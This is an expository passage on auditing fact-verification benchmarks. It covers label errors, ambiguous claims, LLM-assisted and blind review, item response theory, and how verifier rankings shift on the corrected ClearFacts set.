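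Label errors and ambiguous claims together make up 16% of the sample, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original datasets for three reasons. Before the audit, they had used a language model to filter out claims it classified as unverifiable, such as those with an unexplained "it" or "this", and this step removed about 42% of the examples. They had also balanced the labels, and they did not check every example by hand.

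AggreFact-CNN shows how balancing can raise the share of faulty labels. Half of the 94 claims in the sample were labelled "unsupported", and at least 26 of those 47 labels were faulty, which is at least 28% of the sample. In the original test set, only 10% of the claims are labelled "unsupported". If the same proportion of those labels were faulty, they would make up about 5.5% of the test set. The filter lowers the share of faulty labels, because it removes many unclear claims before the count. These numbers are therefore not enough to calculate the rate for the original datasets.

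### Reviewers who see neither label nor verdict

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, reviewers saw neither the original label nor the models' verdict, and read every disagreement instead of a selection made by LLM judges.

The material was 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, an older benchmark for factual consistency. The verifier was an ensemble of two models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, each of which ran with four differently worded prompts. The models wrote no rationale and answered only 0 (inconsistent with the evidence) or 1 (consistent), which correspond to unsupported and supported. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the ensemble averages these probabilities:

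$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{m=1}^{2} \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{m,k}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the claim with its evidence, $y$ is a verdict, and $p_{m,k}$ is the probability from model $m$ with prompt $k$. The ensemble's answer is the verdict with the higher average probability, and that average is its confidence.

In one example the evidence describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and a chatbot's reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The ensemble chose "consistent" with a confidence of 0.98, and the experts agreed with it. (The filter that Seo and colleagues used would probably have removed this claim because of the word "she".)

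The experts were two of the paper's authors. They read the disagreements in shuffled order and rated each one separately, then met to discuss the cases they had rated differently. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Dataset | Material | Ensemble contradicts the label | Label errors in the sample | Lower bound for the full dataset | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
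|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 28% |

Label errors affected between 6% and 21% of the examples. The lower bounds come from 95% confidence intervals, which account for the small samples. They don't count wrong labels that the ensemble agreed with, because Nahum and colleagues assumed those labels were correct.

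When the ensemble contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. At low confidence, the label was right more often than not, although the experts still found some errors. A team with little time could find more errors per hour by reading only the most confident disagreements, but it would miss errors among the others and could not report an error rate for the dataset. Each model on its own showed the same trend, though it was flatter for some, such as Mistral 7B. Larger ensembles detected errors better and more consistently, which is the main argument for paying for several models and prompts.

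The experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples before discussing them and on 93.2% afterwards. Of the ratings they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found an error that the other had missed. Even a careful reader overlooks small errors, so a lone reviewer will tend to accept too many claims.

Ordinary crowd workers did far worse. Nahum and colleagues recruited some through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with only light entry requirements, and rejected almost half of their submissions for reasons such as copied or meaningless explanations. Agreement among the accepted answers was still close to chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the examples that all three workers called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the experts' final label. An audit that relied on such reviewers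 could easily introduce more errors than it removed.

The error rates from the two audits are not directly comparable, partly because the teams handled doubt differently. Nahum and colleagues discussed disputed examples to reach a verdict and left very few unresolved. Seo and colleagues counted a claim as ambiguous if even one reviewer was unsure. The same claim could therefore count as a label error in one study and as ambiguous in the other.

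### Errors that these audits miss

No person reviewed about half of the disagreements in the audit by Seo and colleagues. The judges rejected the rationales for roughly 350 examples, which kept their original labels in the corrected benchmark. But a model can reach the right verdict by poor reasoning, or leave a step out of its explanation, and in such cases the benchmark keeps a wrong label. The judges were also not very reliable, since both reviewers found fault with 68 of the rationales that all three judges had passed. Because the three judges were one model with three prompts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

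Seo and colleagues say preliminary experiments showed only a small share of problem cases among the examples they did not inspect, but they give no figures. Reading all roughly 700 disagreements would have taken about 93 hours instead of 46, which seems reasonable for a benchmark that many researchers will use.

Neither study's method can find a wrong label if the models agree with it. All four models agreed with the label on about 1,050 of the examples that Seo and colleagues used, and the ensemble agreed with the label on about 460 of the 640 examples in the other study. Since models often share mistakes, some of these labels may still be wrong. Nahum and colleagues also mention that a model whose training data included a public dataset may have memorised the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones, and would then repeat those errors.

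Reviewers could estimate how much an audit misses by checking a random sample from each unread group. If they check $n$ labels and find none wrong, the error rate in that group is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If 60 labels sampled from the 350 rejected disagreements were all correct, the error rate there would be below about 5%, or at most about 18 wrong labels. If 100 sampled from the 1,050 agreements were all correct, the rate would be below about 3%, or at most about 31 wrong labels. At the pace of the original audit, the two checks would take two reviewers about 21 hours in total. Neither paper reports an error rate for samples of this kind.

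A persuasive rationale may also sway the reviewers. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, reviewers assessed a model's argument instead of labelling the claim afresh, and the judges had already selected arguments that looked complete and coherent. The instructions also encouraged reviewers to ask ChatGPT for help, but warned them not to trust it fully. GPT-4o was one of the four verifiers, so a reviewer who consulted ChatGPT may have received a second opinion from a closely related model. The reviewers rejected 68 rationales outright, but nobody measured how often they would have reached a different conclusion without seeing the model's argument.

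Blind review avoids this problem, but reviewers may miss a sentence deep in a long document that the model's rationale would have pointed them to. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of hallucinations in medical answers, describes a procedure that keeps some of both advantages. Annotators and an LLM judge propose possible errors, and an adjudicator decides which are real. The adjudicator reads the passage and assesses any errors and their severity before reading the comments from the annotators and the judge. An audit of fact verifiers could use the same order, showing reviewers the rationale only after they have recorded a verdict. Auditors could then also count how often the rationale changed a reviewer's mind.

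### Asking a model to propose errors

Some methods can find wrong labels that no verifier has contradicted. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked a model to list possible errors and had people decide which were real. They started with 1,650 summaries from the DeFacto dataset, whose annotators had described the errors they found and labelled 500 of the summaries as consistent with the source.

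The prompt told GPT-4o that the summary contained errors, even if nobody had found any, and asked for all of them. This produced many false alarms, which the human reviewers removed. Recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries originally labelled consistent, 128 contained at least one error. The reviewers also discarded 181 summaries from the whole set because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real. Only 284 of the 500 kept the "consistent" label.

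That is a much higher rate of false "supported" labels than the disagreement audits suggest, although the summaries come from a different dataset. Part of the reason may be how the model had to answer. In later tests, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that models caught more of the faulty summaries when they had to list every error than when they gave a single verdict on the whole summary. An audit that relies on single verdicts will probably miss some of these errors because the model's verdict matches the wrong label.

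A list of proposed errors can show that a claim labelled supported is unsupported, but it gives no reason to restore a claim that annotators wrongly rejected. This method therefore complements the audit by Seo and colleagues, in which most corrections restored such claims. It also has some of the same weaknesses, because reviewers saw the model's suggestions before deciding and most summaries had only one reviewer. Two people reviewed 150 of the summaries and agreed on 88% of the proposed errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain unrecorded.

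### Patterns in the answers of many models

The method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) requires only a record of which models matched the label on each item, without rationales or proposed errors. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to almost 21,000 items in seven benchmarks. These benchmarks test multiple-choice knowledge and the ability to pick the better of several answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about fact verification.

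Item response theory comes from the design of school and psychological tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version used here, the probability that model $m$ matches the recorded answer to item $i$ is

$$P = c_i + \frac{d_i - c_i}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor $c_i$ is roughly the chance of matching by luck. The ceiling $d_i$ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the recorded answer.

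On a sound item the ceiling is close to 1, even if the item is hard. On a mislabelled item, stronger models match the label less often, because they are more likely to know the right answer. Land and Bikel fit the curve for each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare how well the two versions explain the models' answers:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

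Here $\ell_i$ is the average log-likelihood of the answers, so a positive difference means that the pattern looks more like a wrong label than a hard question. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Among the 200 strongest flags, excluding matters of taste, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgements, so the percentages partly measure agreement with another strong model, although Land and Bikel also read the strongest flags themselves.

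Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models miss the recorded answer works nearly as well as the statistical method, with 91.5% precision for the top 200 items compared with 95%. The statistical method also needs many models. For its 100 strongest flags, precision falls from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven, where simple counting works better. The four verifiers that Seo and colleagues used would be far too few. A public leaderboard could supply enough data if it stored every system's verdict on every claim.

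The method can mistake a correct label for an error when strong models share a mistake. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel treat as correctly labelled because two independent experts had to answer each one correctly. On the six flagged questions, weak models seemed to guess while strong models gave the same plausible wrong answer, which is the pattern a label error would produce. Land and Bikel therefore use the flags to choose items for review rather than to change labels automatically.

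Fact verifiers would complicate the method, because they differ in strictness as well as ability. If the strongest verifiers were all stricter than the annotators, the method would flag some claims only because of that difference in strictness.

The calculation excludes items on which every model gives the same answer, because they cannot separate strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel read the 27 of these items on which all the general language models had contradicted the label. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste, so they found none on which all the models were wrong. Labels that every model contradicts are well worth checking, and they can be found without statistics.

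Many of the errors came from older datasets. One arithmetic question asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each of them eats four a day. The benchmark's builders copied the recorded answer, 150, from an earlier dataset. The right answer, 240, is not among the options. LLM-AggreFact can inherit errors in the same way, because it reuses the labels of earlier datasets.

People can check every label in a small benchmark. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports that human checkers found annotation errors in about 42% of 375 examples from two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Translating sentences into logic is a different task from fact verification, so we can infer little about LLM-AggreFact from this figure. But the examples were checked whether or not a model disagreed with their labels, so the result is an error rate for those examples and not just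 a count of the errors that models helped to find.

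## Claims without one right verdict

Some disagreements about a label persist no matter how carefully people read. The annotators may have applied a different standard from the verifier, or the claim may lack context that readers need. Even when the standard is agreed and the claim is complete, loose wording or incomplete evidence can make two verdicts defensible, as in most of the 159 claims that Seo and colleagues set aside as ambiguous.

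### Supported or correct

Suppose a question asks what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the dataset's reference answer is "Blue". A model answers that it is blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean. The reference doesn't mention the shade, but the answer contains nothing false. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, use this example to separate two standards that researchers often run together under the word "hallucination". By the support standard, an answer fails if the reference does not back every claim in it. By the correctness standard, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or gives a specific detail that is false. In symbols, for an answer $a$ that makes the set of claims $C_a$, and a set of reference answers $R$:

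$$y_{\text{support}} = 1 \iff R \not\models c \ \text{ for some } c \in C_a$$

$$y_{\text{correct}} = 1 \iff \left( R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ c \in V \setminus T \right) \ \text{ for some } c \in C_a$$

A value of 1 marks a hallucination. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means that it contradicts $c$. $V$ is the set of verifiable claims, which state something specific, such as a name, date or number. $T$ is the set of claims that annotators judge true, using outside sources if needed, so $V \setminus T$ contains the specific claims that are false.

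| Reference | Answer | By the support standard | By the correctness standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Lyon" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Paris | "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Paris | "I am not sure" | No hallucination | No hallucination |
| Blue | "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" | Hallucination | No hallucination |

The standards lead to different verdicts in the last row, where the answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Under the formulas, they would also do so if the reference were wrong, because it could then support a false claim.

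Valjakka and colleagues tested how much this matters by having three small open models each answer 300 questions from three question-answering datasets. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers by the correctness standard and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90%. Seven language models then judged the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. Under another, a claim's absence from the reference did not count as a contradiction, and correct additional details were acceptable.

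The table adds up the published results for four of the seven judges. A false alarm is a correct answer that the judge flagged, and a miss is a faulty answer that it passed. There were 499 correct answers and 401 faulty ones.

| Judge | False alarms: support prompt | False alarms: correctness prompt | Misses: support prompt | Misses: correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
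| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers that Mistral-7B had written. Of the four judges, it arguably followed the prompt most closely, since the references are only a few words long and almost any full sentence adds something to them. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instruction loosely, so its verdicts were close to the human labels with either prompt. Llama-3-8B, the weakest of the four, became too lenient with the correctness prompt and passed most of the faulty answers.

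GPT-5-mini agreed more closely with the human labels when given the correctness prompt instead of the support prompt. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on Llama's answers, from 0.50 to 0.77 on Gemma's and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Mistral's. The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have accounted for the gain, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the support prompt and a short version of the correctness prompt. They then ran GPT-5-mini with all four prompts on the 900 answers.

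| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Support standard | Kappa 0.41, 266 false alarms | Kappa 0.31, 317 false alarms |
| Correctness standard | Kappa 0.71, 60 false alarms | Kappa 0.74, 56 false alarms |

The standard accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The short correctness prompt differs from the short support prompt by little more than a new definition and one sentence allowing missing information if it is true. In a further test, deleting the added details from answers cut the false alarm rate under the support prompt from 53% to 23%, which is consistent with true additions causing most of the false alarms.

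The study relies on a single annotator's labels as the truth, and 258 of the answers stop mid-sentence because they hit a length limit. Judges agreed with the annotator much less on those answers. But the change of prompt helped GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 on both complete and cut-off answers, so the main result does not depend on the cut-off ones.

By definition, a fact verifier applies the support standard, which means judging whether the evidence supports the claim. If a benchmark's annotators relied instead on what they knew to be true, the verifier will look too strict whenever a claim adds a true detail that is not in the evidence, and too lenient whenever a claim repeats a falsehood from the evidence. A stronger verifier would not fix this mismatch. The easy remedy is to write the standard down, give it to annotators and models in the same words, and check a small sample of labels against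 it by hand.

### Claims that make no sense alone

Some claims cannot be checked as written. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could refer to anything. To remove such claims, they gave every claim to Llama 3.1 405B without its document and instructed the model to classify it as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable, avoiding "verifiable" when in doubt. They kept only the claims classified as verifiable, which removed 42% of the examples. Another filter removed 3% that copied the document almost word for word.

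The first filter affected some datasets far more than others. In a separate test with 100 claims from each, it removed the following numbers:

| Dataset | Removed | Dataset | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 85 | Hover | 38 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 71 | CoverBench | 30 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 71 | Wice | 26 |
| LFQA | 68 | AggreFact-CNN | 25 |
| ExpertQA | 63 | SciFact | 24 |
| ClaimVerify | 59 | AggreFact-XSum | 22 |
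| FactCheck-GPT | 38 | Reveal | 6 |

The six datasets that lost more than half of their claims consist largely of sentences from longer answers or summaries, where words like "it" and "he" refer to someone or something in an earlier sentence. An AggreFact-CNN claim is a whole summary, which usually introduces the people it mentions.

Many of the discarded claims are easy to check against the document. One from RAGTruth states that "it" has a rating of 4.0 stars based on three reviews. The evidence for each of RAGTruth's business descriptions is data on a single business, so a reader would know what "it" means. Seo and colleagues accepted losing good claims to get a set in which every claim was verifiable. They warn that the numbers above do not show what share of each dataset is verifiable.

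Still, a developer who checks a chatbot's summaries sentence by sentence will mostly see the kind of sentence that the filter removed. The filter kept only 15 of every 100 RAGTruth claims, and a verifier's score on those may be a poor guide to its performance on the other 85.

A system can also repair such claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that gives a language model the sentence to be checked, the surrounding sentences and the user's question. If a group of readers would probably agree on what the sentence means, the model rewrites it with the missing information in brackets. "John has called for peace" might become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a reviewer which parts are inferred and therefore less certain.

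Claimify discards a sentence as ambiguous only if the context does not settle its meaning. For example, it would discard a sentence that credits AI with progress in clean energy and farming at two companies if nothing nearby showed whether each company had made progress in both fields. In answers from Microsoft Copilot, the share of such sentences was between 2.4% and 5.4%, depending on which model ran Claimify. The comparison with 42% is loose because the texts are different, Claimify discards opinions in an earlier step, and it relies on the model's own judgement of what can be resolved, which may be overconfident. But a gap this wide suggests that the surrounding text could have settled the meaning of most of the claims that the filter discarded.

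Metropolitansky and Larson also doubt that anyone can tell whether a claim is complete just by reading it. In one of their examples, "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount in a split decision. The claim does not name the court, but only one court fits. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast, a verifier might find that he opposes regulation of something else and reject a claim that was accurate in context. A filter given only the claim would tend to reject the court example and keep the Smith one.

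Their alternative is to test whether the missing context changes the result. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the context allows, and the system searches for evidence and reaches a verdict on each version. The omission matters if the verdicts differ, but it can also matter when they agree. A search on "Miller has been described as an architect" could turn up a building designer called Miller, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. Both versions would be judged "supported", but the verdict on the version without context would rest on evidence about the wrong man.

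### Evidence that leaves two verdicts open

Seo and colleagues sorted GrayFacts, their set of ambiguous claims, by the main cause of doubt.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document discusses a fashion photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson |
| Language: a word or sentence has several meanings | 29.6% | A betting company responds to criticism of a tweet with "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologised |
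| Knowledge: the verdict needs a fact from outside the document | 20.1% | The document lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numbers: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds" |
| Other | 2.5% | |

A claim can belong in more than one row. In an example from AggreFact-CNN, the verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. A reader has to infer from context that "United" means Manchester United and already know that the club's nickname is the Red Devils. The model made both connections and labelled the claim supported. An annotator who doesn't follow football could not have made the second connection from the document alone. The team first filed the example under knowledge and later noticed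 that context was involved too.

GrayFacts is a broad collection. The reviewers' instructions listed these same four types as examples of debatable points and included common knowledge, such as that Christmas is in December. One reviewer's doubt was enough to include a claim, so the set contains some that few people would question, such as one that gives 197.9 as "around 198".

*AMBIFC*, a dataset with more readers per claim, provides better evidence that careful readers reach different verdicts. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues turned yes-or-no search questions into about 10,700 claims and paired them with Wikipedia passages. Annotators decided whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. If either of the first two annotators found evidence in a passage, at least three more read it.

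| Claim | Evidence | Supports | Neutral | Refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | Most adults have four, but some have none, fewer or more | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Steve Carell will appear on the office season 9 | He returned for a cameo in the series finale | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | They match British coins in size, weight and metal, and occasionally circulate in Britain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
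| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Keeping one is legal in Britain without a licence | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. The team reviewed about 12,000 pieces of the annotators' work and found that 3.2% departed from the guidelines. Annotators could also mark a verdict as uncertain. Where at least one did so, or marked a neutral passage as relevant, agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), compared with 0.55 for other passages with five or more readers. So the annotators often knew that another reading was possible.

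Annotators who gave different verdicts had often relied on different sentences. In passages with conflicting verdicts, agreement on which sentences counted as evidence was 0.26 among all annotators and 0.57 among those who had reached the same verdict. Glockner and colleagues also examined 384 examples for types of inference that might divide readers. Vague words such as "can", and general claims that hold only in some places or conditions, were associated with the largest drops in agreement. Together, the features they measured explained 37% of the variation.

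Some of these disagreements disappear when "refutes" and "neutral" both count as unsupported. Six of seven readers would then call the coin claim unsupported, and six of seven would say the same of the skunk claim. Readers still split three to two on the wisdom teeth claim. A benchmark with only two verdicts therefore contains less ambiguity than AmbiFC's three-way votes suggest. The remaining disagreements are mainly about how much a reader may infer.

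### What the scores on GrayFacts measure

Seo and colleagues scored nine verifiers on GrayFacts against the original labels. The reasoning model o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, lower than the 13.5 of Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. The seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored highest, at 30.9. The team suggests that these odd-looking results arise because the source datasets differ subtly in how their annotators labelled ambiguous cases.

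The way the claims were selected explains most of the pattern without that hypothesis. GrayFacts includes only claims whose labels at least one of four strong models had contradicted. The team left those four models out of the comparison, but the remaining general models used the same prompt, and some are closely related to the excluded ones. A verifier that resembles the four will also contradict the labels, so the selection will give it a low score.

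The set's original labels are also very unbalanced. Only a split of 20 supported and 139 unsupported fits the published scores and verdict counts. The audit's lenient prompt would tend to produce this imbalance. The counts in the table below follow from the published percentages, and the first and last rows show two programs that ignore the evidence.

| Verifier | Claims called supported, out of 159 | Verdicts that match the original label | Macro F1 |
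|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 159 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 138 | 13 | 8.2 |
| o1 | 136 | 15 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 135 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 | 54 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 89 | 60 | 30.9 |
| Always "unsupported" | 0 | 139 | 46.6 |

The scores mainly reflect how strict each model was. Rejecting every claim would have scored higher than any of the models, and coin flips would have scored about 42. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MiniCheck did better than o1 because they accepted 56% of the claims, while o1 accepted 86%. Llama 3.1 8B was about as lenient as o1, and its four-point lead over o1 amounts to roughly six claims.

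Strictness also accounts for the models' lower agreement on ambiguous claims. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 69.2% of these claims, compared with 85.3% of the clear ones, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign of greater uncertainty. But o1 accepted 136 of the ambiguous claims and Claude accepted 89, so they had to disagree on at least 47. They disagreed on 49, and in 48 of those cases o1 accepted the claim and Claude rejected it. The two models therefore seem to have ranked the claims in nearly the same order but used different thresholds for accepting them.

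The prompt can greatly change how many of these claims a model accepts. A few-shot prompt was also tested, with an instruction to reject a claim if any of its information is missing from the document. The share of GrayFacts claims accepted fell from 86% to 60% for o1, from 56% to 39% for Claude, and from 82% to 52% for o3-mini. The claims and documents were the same, so much of each model's apparent leniency comes from its instructions.

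The verifiers also differ by type of claim. MiniCheck accepted only 5 of the 16 claims that depend on rounding, while Claude accepted 11 and o1 accepted all 16. If most people would accept a rounded figure such as "around 198", MiniCheck is too strict on these claims, even though being strict helps its score.

The team may well still be right that annotators of different datasets drew the line in different places. To test this, researchers would have to find ambiguous claims without using the models' verdicts, for example by having several people read a random sample, and then compare the original labels across datasets.

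### Ways of treating unclear claims

Removing unclear claims makes sense for comparing verifiers, since a claim with no right verdict can't show which one is better. But the filters and the audit together discard about half of the original claims, so the comparison leaves out a kind of claim that a verifier in daily use still has to give a verdict on.

Seo and colleagues also report the ambiguous claims separately. Macro F1 is a poor measure for these claims, for the reasons above. The share that a verifier accepts is more useful, and the team gives it for each type of ambiguity, noting that neither a high nor a low share is better. It shows whether a verifier tends to accept or reject claims when the evidence falls slightly short. Someone who checks drug information would probably want a verifier that accepts 40% of such claims, while one that accepts 85% may be fine for film summaries.

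Several of the datasets behind LLM-AggreFact originally had a third verdict for partly supported claims. This verdict suits a claim with separable parts. The claim about the betting company is a summary of four sentences, and the only real doubt is about the word "apologizes". Splitting the summary into smaller claims would convey the same thing more precisely. The middle verdict is misleading for a claim like the one about wisdom teeth, which has only one part, because readers disagree about whether the evidence is enough. If the same label covers both situations, a user can't tell whether part of the claim is wrong or readers disagreed about it.

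Glockner and colleagues keep all of the annotators' verdicts and ask the verifier to predict how they were divided. If $y_v$ is the share of annotators who chose verdict $v$ and $\hat{y}_v$ is the verifier's prediction, the score for one example is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} |\hat{y}_v - y_v|$$

For the skunk claim, a verifier that is certain of "refutes" scores 0.71, while one that predicts 10% "supports", 20% "neutral" and 70% "refutes" scores 0.94. Giving each example a single label loses a lot of information here. Such labels would agree with 93% of the annotations on the passages that nobody marked as unclear, but with only 67% on the rest.

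A model trained on single labels averaged 0.77 on this measure, and the same model trained on the vote shares averaged 0.83. Adding ambiguous examples to the training data raised the score on ambiguous passages from 0.64 to 0.75 and lowered it only slightly on clear ones, from 0.93 to 0.91.

The method needs five or more readers per example, and even five votes give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would divide. A user also has to turn the prediction into a decision, perhaps by sending a claim to a person whenever the verifier predicts that more than a fifth of readers would reject it. For a benchmark that already has one label per claim, it would be reasonable to collect extra votes only for the claims that an audit identifies as debatable.

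Annotators' votes are informative only if the annotators notice the errors, and in medical text they often don't. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed the sections of chatbot answers on which first-pass annotators, some of them without medical training, disagreed with one another or with an LLM judge. Measured against the resulting labels, a single first-pass annotator had found only about a fifth of the faulty sections. A four-to-one vote for "no error" in such data may therefore mean that four annotators overlooked an error.

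Adjudicators also disagreed with one another. Two medical experts judging the same section disagreed in 19% of cases, two fact-checkers in 33%, and an expert and a fact-checker in 27%. In 12% of their first judgements, the experts indicated that they would need to do more research. These rates would probably be lower in a random sample, because the sections were in the pool only after someone had disagreed about them. Still, they show that an adjudicator's verdict on a disputed claim is one more informed opinion, and that a benchmark should record when a second adjudicator disagrees.

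The choice of labels can greatly change a verifier's measured precision. Only 2% of the LLM judge's flags were correct when the labels covered just the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, but 90% were correct when the adjudicated labels were added. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated, because the judge had proposed many of the disputed sections itself and the adjudicators read its comments before making their final decision.

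The researchers then applied the same procedure to MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers with expert labels. Adjudicators found errors in 78% of the sections that the judge had flagged and the original annotators had passed. Some of these were oversights, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a test during pregnancy. Others came from a difference in standards, since MedExpert's annotators were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm. One disputed statement was about how to categorise a cheese in advice on what to eat while pregnant. A benchmark's designers have to decide whether that counts as a medical error before adjudicators can label it.

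## Correcting a benchmark and scoring again

A verifier's score can change a lot when the labels change, even if every verdict stays the same. Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels, removed the 159 ambiguous claims, and scored the verifiers again on the remaining 1,590 claims, which they called ClearFacts. MiniCheck's score rose, but it fell from second place to fifth.

The published totals and the split of labels in the ambiguous set allow only one breakdown of the changes:

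| Original label | Claims | Label kept | Label reversed | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 876 | 818 | 38 | 20 |
| Unsupported | 873 | 655 | 79 | 139 |

A quarter of the "unsupported" labels were reversed or removed, compared with 7% of the "supported" ones. The number of supported claims rose in six datasets, stayed the same in RAGTruth and fell in the other seven. Only SciFact ended with more unsupported claims than it started with.

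### What happened to the scores

The table gives macro F1 for the nine verifiers that Seo and colleagues ranked. All except MiniCheck used the same zero-shot prompt. R1-Qwen and R1-Llama are Qwen and Llama models retrained on the output of R1, a reasoning model.

| Verifier | Before (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 10.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 7.8 |
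| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 12.7 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 12.1 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 8.2 |

Removing the ambiguous claims and correcting the labels each account for about half of the gains. The middle column below is an estimate from the published scores and counts.

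| Verifier | All 1,749 claims, old labels | The 1,590 clear claims, old labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | about 81 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | about 79 | 85.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | about 77 | 81.2 |

Removing the ambiguous claims would by itself have put o1 ahead of MiniCheck. o1 had accepted most of those claims, usually contradicting the label, so removing them would have raised its score more than MiniCheck's. Its verdicts also matched roughly 105 to 110 of the 117 corrected labels, while MiniCheck's matched about 90.

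### How firm the new ranking is

Seo and colleagues conclude that label errors and ambiguity can significantly affect model rankings. In their table, however, the eight general language models keep the same order. The only change is that MiniCheck drops below three of them.

Some of the gaps are also within sampling error, the amount by which a score would vary if the team had drawn a different sample of claims. Macro F1 is close to plain accuracy here, so the usual formula for a proportion gives a good approximation. For a score of 73% on 1,749 claims, the standard error is

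$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{1749}} \approx 0.011$$

or about one percentage point. When two verifiers check the same claims, the standard error of the gap between them is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of the $n$ claims on which they give different verdicts. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ on 14.7% of ClearFacts, so the standard error of their gap is also about one point, and Claude's lead of 0.6 points is effectively a tie.

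MiniCheck's original lead of 0.7 points over o1 was probably a tie too. After the corrections, it trails o1 by 4.2 points on ClearFacts, well beyond sampling error. Its fall from second to fifth is much less certain, because it is half a point behind R1-Llama and level with Qwen2.5 to one decimal place.

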